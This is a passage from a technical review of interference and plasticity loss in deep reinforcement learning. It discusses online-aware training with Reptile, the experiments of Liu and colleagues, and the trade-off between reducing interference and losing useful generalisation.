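Abbas and colleagues replaced ReLU units with *concatenated ReLU* units, which output both the positive and the negative part of their input, so that one half passes a gradient unless the input is exactly zero. This eased the loss of plasticity, but the agents still could not make effective use of their past experience, which they attribute to interference. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* (2026) also treats churn and a falling kernel rank as sources of plasticity loss. Its remedy is a layer that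 blends a fixed pathway with a trainable one, in proportions that depend on the input.

### Training for the effects of later updates

All the remedies so far weaken coupling or resist change without checking whether the change would help. Liu and colleagues took a different approach in 2023 with what they call *online-aware* training. It looks for weights from which further updates will leave the errors low. The objective is

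J(θ) = average over B of L_B(U_Bⁿ(θ))

Here B is a set of stored transitions, L_B is their average squared TD error, and U_Bⁿ(θ) gives the weights after n ordinary updates on batches from B. Ordinary training minimises the error at the current weights θ, whereas minimising this objective reduces the error after those n updates. The objective is lower if the updates help one another than if they undo one another.

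Differentiating through all n updates is expensive, so they used *Reptile*, a cheaper approximation from research on training networks to learn quickly. At each step of the environment, the program does the following:

1. It copies the current weights θ.
2. It takes n small gradient steps from the copy, each on a new random batch, and arrives at weights θₙ.
3. It moves the real weights part of the way there: θ ← θ + α(θₙ − θ).

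The procedure never calculates interference, but an expansion shows why it can reduce it. Take n = 2, a small inner step size β, and fixed targets. Let g₁ and g₂ be the loss gradients of the two batches at θ, and H₂ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the second batch. Then

θ₂ − θ ≈ −β(g₁ + g₂) + β²H₂g₁

The g₁ + g₂ term is ordinary training. Because the two batches come in random order, the last term averages to β²/2 times the gradient of g₁ · g₂. Reptile therefore also moves the weights towards values where the two gradients are more aligned, so that an update for one batch helps the other.

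The alignment term has a small weight, however. For n steps, its weight relative to the ordinary loss gradient is β(n − 1)/4, which is about 0.05 at the largest values Liu and colleagues tried (β = 0.01 and n = 20). The term's influence therefore depends on how large the alignment gradient is.

#### The experiment without target networks

Liu and colleagues started with Deep Q-iteration without target networks, where they had measured the most interference. The tasks were Acrobot and Cartpole. The networks had 128 units in each hidden layer, the replay buffer held 10,000 transitions, and training lasted 400 iterations of 100 steps. They compared four agents:

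- *Baseline* used ordinary updates on batches of 64.
- *Online-aware* took 5, 10 or 20 inner steps before each real update.
- *Large* used ordinary updates on batches of 640, 1,280 or 2,560, to check whether seeing more data was enough.
- *Gradient alignment* drew two batches and added a term to the loss that directly rewarded a large inner product between their loss gradients.

They tuned each agent by its average performance over the last 200 iterations, then averaged its return, interference and degradation over those iterations across 30 runs.

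Online-aware training substantially reduced interference and degradation and improved the return. Neither alternative reduced interference nearly as well, and one of them, Large, generally performed poorly and increased interference in two cases. In individual Acrobot runs, the baseline often failed to learn or keep a good policy, while the online-aware agent was steadier and scored higher.

Rewarding alignment directly worked less well, which is odd because Reptile also encourages alignment. This may be because the inner product of loss gradients can grow without any improvement in sharing. If A and B both have positive errors, doubling the errors quadruples the inner product, so the reward partly favours larger errors. The online-aware objective includes the errors themselves and doesn't reward making them larger.

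The large-batch control makes it unlikely that the amount of data explains the gains, but two features of Reptile remain uncontrolled. Reptile takes 5 to 20 sequential gradient steps per real update, whereas the control takes one, and many small steps can fit a moving target better than one step on a big batch. When α is below 1, Reptile also moves only part of the way to the result, which smooths out noise. Lookahead, a general-purpose optimiser used in supervised learning, follows the same rule. An agent that took the same number of ordinary updates per environment step would test the first explanation, and one that smoothed its weights another way would help to test the second.

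The fall in measured interference is also not fully independent of the training objective, because Update Interference compares squared TD errors and the online-aware objective is itself a squared TD error. An agent with smaller errors makes smaller updates, so it disturbs other estimates less even if its gradients overlap as much as before.

#### The experiment with target networks

Target networks left less interference to remove, so Liu and colleagues used networks with 512 units per layer, the width at which they had found more interference. Online-aware training helped noticeably in Cartpole, where the baseline's return dropped from time to time and the online-aware agent's was much more stable. It helped only slightly in Acrobot, where the baseline already learned reasonably well.

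Among the agents other than Large, online-aware training had the least interference and the best performance, followed on both measures by gradient alignment and then the baseline. Large did not fit this pattern. It beat the online-aware agent in Acrobot but did worse than the baseline in Cartpole.

### Less interference or better optimisation?

Better optimisation could also explain most of these gains, but within the training data it is partly the same thing as less interference. If training uses only A and B, their kernel matrix has eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2. Errors of equal size and the same sign shrink at a rate proportional to 1.8, while errors of equal size and opposite sign shrink nine times more slowly, because each update partly undoes the other. Removing the coupling would make both kinds of error shrink at the same rate, which can be described either as better conditioning or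 as updates no longer conflicting.

Slow optimisation would make new estimates improve slowly, whereas catastrophic interference would make estimates worse after the agent has learned them and stopped training on them. The experiments that best isolate interference are therefore those in which an agent lost something it had learned and a remedy prevented the loss. In Mountain Car, the Sarsa agent with ordinary features improved and then declined, and sparse features prevented the decline. The small-buffer experiment is the next best evidence, because elephant units helped most where agents replayed the least old data. In the online-aware experiments, the benefit was again largest where interference had been highest, but those agents also had the most room to improve.

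PreQN, CHAIN and the Atari results with elephant units are weaker evidence. Their agents learned well with less coupling or less churn, but the researchers did not show that old estimates got worse without these methods, and optimisation may explain some or all of the difference. C-CHAIN's gains were in learning new levels.

Differences in exploration cannot explain the Mountain Car prediction result or the Implicit Q-learning result on fixed data. In all the other experiments, an agent with steadier estimates also behaved differently and collected different data, which may have helped or hurt it.

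### What is lost along with the interference

Suppressing coupling also removes positive generalisation. When B's target is 3.5, an update for A improves B's estimate. If the kernel between A and B were zero, B's error would stay the same until the agent visited B. In a small task the agent soon does, but in an Atari game it may never see exactly the same screen twice.

The benefit of locality also depends on how similarity between states is defined. Binned inputs and bell-shaped units separate states whose inputs differ, but two states can have similar inputs and need opposite actions. In the Two-Room gridworld, the same position in the two rooms differs only in the room number. If each of the three inputs had its own bins, those two states would share two bins out of three, and the network would still couple them strongly. The tile coder avoided this only because it used separate tiles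 for each room.

C-CHAIN, which reduces churn, learned slowly at first on a sequence of Mountain Car tasks, in which the car must first discover how to reach the goal, but it kept improving. Ordinary PPO learned faster, but its performance then collapsed. Tang and colleagues suggest that reducing churn may have slowed the spread of useful exploratory behaviour from the states where the agent learned it to others. By the end, C-CHAIN had the best average return of the methods they compared on that sequence.
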